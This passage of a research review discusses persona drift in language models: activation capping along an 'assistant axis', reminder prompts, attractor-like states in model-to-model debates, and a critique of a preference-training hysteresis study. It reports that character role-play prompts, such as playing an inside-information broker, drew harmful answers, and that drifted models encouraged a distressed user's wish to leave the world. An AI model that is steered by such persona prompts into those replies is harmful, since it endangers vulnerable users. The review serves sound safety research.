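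In one conversation, Qwen returned to normal without any steering. The user's first message told it to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's position fell far below the normal range. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position gradually returned to normal. When then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the sampled replies, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests.

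Qwen's behaviour recovered only partly. It still gave harmful answers about half the time, even though its position on the axis looked normal. When Lu and colleagues asked harmful questions without giving the models a character to play, the three models gave harmful answers in only 0.5% to 4.5% of cases. The instruction to play a broker was still in Qwen's context, and it probably influenced the answer in ways this one axis doesn't measure.

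### Capping and the missing test

Lu and colleagues limited drift with activation capping, which raises an activation's position along the axis to a threshold $\tau$ if it is lower:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position. If $\tau$ is 10 and the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds $3v$ and raises the position to 10.

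The threshold that worked best was close to the assistant's average position. Many ordinary activations presumably lie a little below that average, so capping probably makes small corrections even when nothing is wrong. The corrections get larger as the model drifts further.

Capping reduced harmful responses to character-based prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some scores rose slightly. It acted on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Without capping, these prompts succeeded in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new prompts.

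They also replayed conversations in which a model had drifted badly. In one, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen gave measured answers about AI consciousness, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress and suggested that the user contact other people.

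Capping was on at every token of these replays, so they test prevention. Lu and colleagues did not report switching it on after drift had begun. A replay could easily test correction by keeping the uncapped replies through, say, the tenth turn and capping from there. The test would have to measure the model's behaviour, because the cap raises a low position to the threshold whether or not the replies improve. It could also add up the amounts by which the cap raises each activation, and compare the total after ten turns of drift with the total in a conversation capped from the start.

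### Reminders on a schedule or on demand

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested the timing of written reminders more directly. It had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Over time, the models tended to show fewer of the behaviours they were meant to portray. Some conversations included reminders at three fixed points, while others included up to five, each given only when ratings by a panel of judge models showed that the behaviour had drifted past a threshold.

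| Content of the reminder | Timing | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder of the character | Fixed or triggered | 22% to 27% |
| Full description of the character | Fixed or triggered | 35% to 38% |
| Instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | Triggered only | 87% |

Leins and colleagues found no evidence that waiting for drift before giving a reminder worked better than giving reminders on a fixed schedule. The reminder's content mattered far more, although they never tried the most effective kind on a fixed schedule, which would still have required the monitor to identify what had drifted. Each reminder was also deleted after one reply, so any lasting benefit had to come through the text of that reply. This makes the design a poor test of whether early reminders stop drift from accumulating.

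Late reminders can help for reasons unrelated to character. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted a short exchange after long coding sessions, reminding the model that it was an AI assistant and demonstrating the required format. Compliance with four new formats rose by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the model's character worked just as well.

### Conversations that settle into a pattern

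If a model's character has a stable state, conversations should approach that state and return to it after a disturbance. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied how conversations approach such a state. They had pairs of models, either two copies of the same model or two different ones, debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic, so the remaining differences reflected how the models talked more than what they talked about.

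Conversations between copies of the same model started close together, then separated into regions typical of each model. Claude Haiku, for example, often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok argued more and agreed less. In squared distance, the gap between each model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own endpoints. The regions also appeared when neither side had a position to defend, and three repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

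When two different models debated, each usually ended up closer to its partner's region. Ko and Geiping measured this pull as

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the endpoints of models A and B when each talks to a copy of itself, and $m_A$ is A's endpoint when it talks to B. A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved the whole way along the line between them. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Models also moved a long way off this line, typically by about 0.8 of its length.

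Part of the measured pull could be due to chance. If $s_A$ is unusually far from B in one run, the next run will probably be closer to B whichever model is the partner, and the formula counts this as a pull. Calculating $\alpha$ with a second run of A against its own copy in place of $m_A$ would measure this effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pull, since models paired with Claude Haiku also commented on the conversation more often than they did with their own copies.

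These experiments don't show whether a settled conversation leaves its usual state when disturbed, or whether it returns afterwards, because the different partner was there from the first turn. Ko and Geiping therefore call the regions "attractor-like". The closest evidence comes from Kaplanski, who inserted text into a running loop and found that some runs changed and stayed changed. To test this in the debates, one could let two copies of a model settle, replace one with a different model for three turns, then bring the original back. A return to the usual region would support the idea of a stable state, and a lasting change would suggest either a second stable state or carry-over from the other model's turns.

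### A detour in preference training

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports hysteresis in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Pollanen treats a higher value of the method's β setting as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, although in the usual derivation a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

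The experiment brought Mistral-7B to the same final β by two paths. The direct path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The detour used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200. Each score is the average log-probability per token of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

| Test | Direct path | Detour | p-value (paired t-test) |
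|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β causes losses that remain after β is reduced, and compares this to metal that hardens as it is worked. But the detour through the higher β had twice as many training steps as the direct path, and there is no direct path of 400 steps to compare it with. If 400 steps at β = 0.01 also weakened the model's logic, the higher setting would not be the cause. Pollanen mentions the extra steps as though they should have helped, but further preference training can also harm a model.

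The statistical evidence is also weak. Each path had five random seeds, and a second test that makes fewer assumptions gave a p-value of 0.0625 for logic, the lowest possible with five pairs. The logic score averages only three questions, whose scores differed widely. In one run at β = 0.01, they were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so a moderate change on one question could turn the average from positive to negative.

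Even if both paths had the same number of steps, a difference in their scores could mean only that the model was still recovering from the higher β. It had only 200 steps at the lower β, and the experiment doesn't show whether its scores had stopped changing. To distinguish a delay from a lasting effect, one could train on the direct path for 400 steps and extend the last stage of both paths until the scores level off. If the paths then end at the same score, the detour only delayed the model. A difference that remains across enough questions and seeds would be much better evidence that the weights retain the effect of the higher β.
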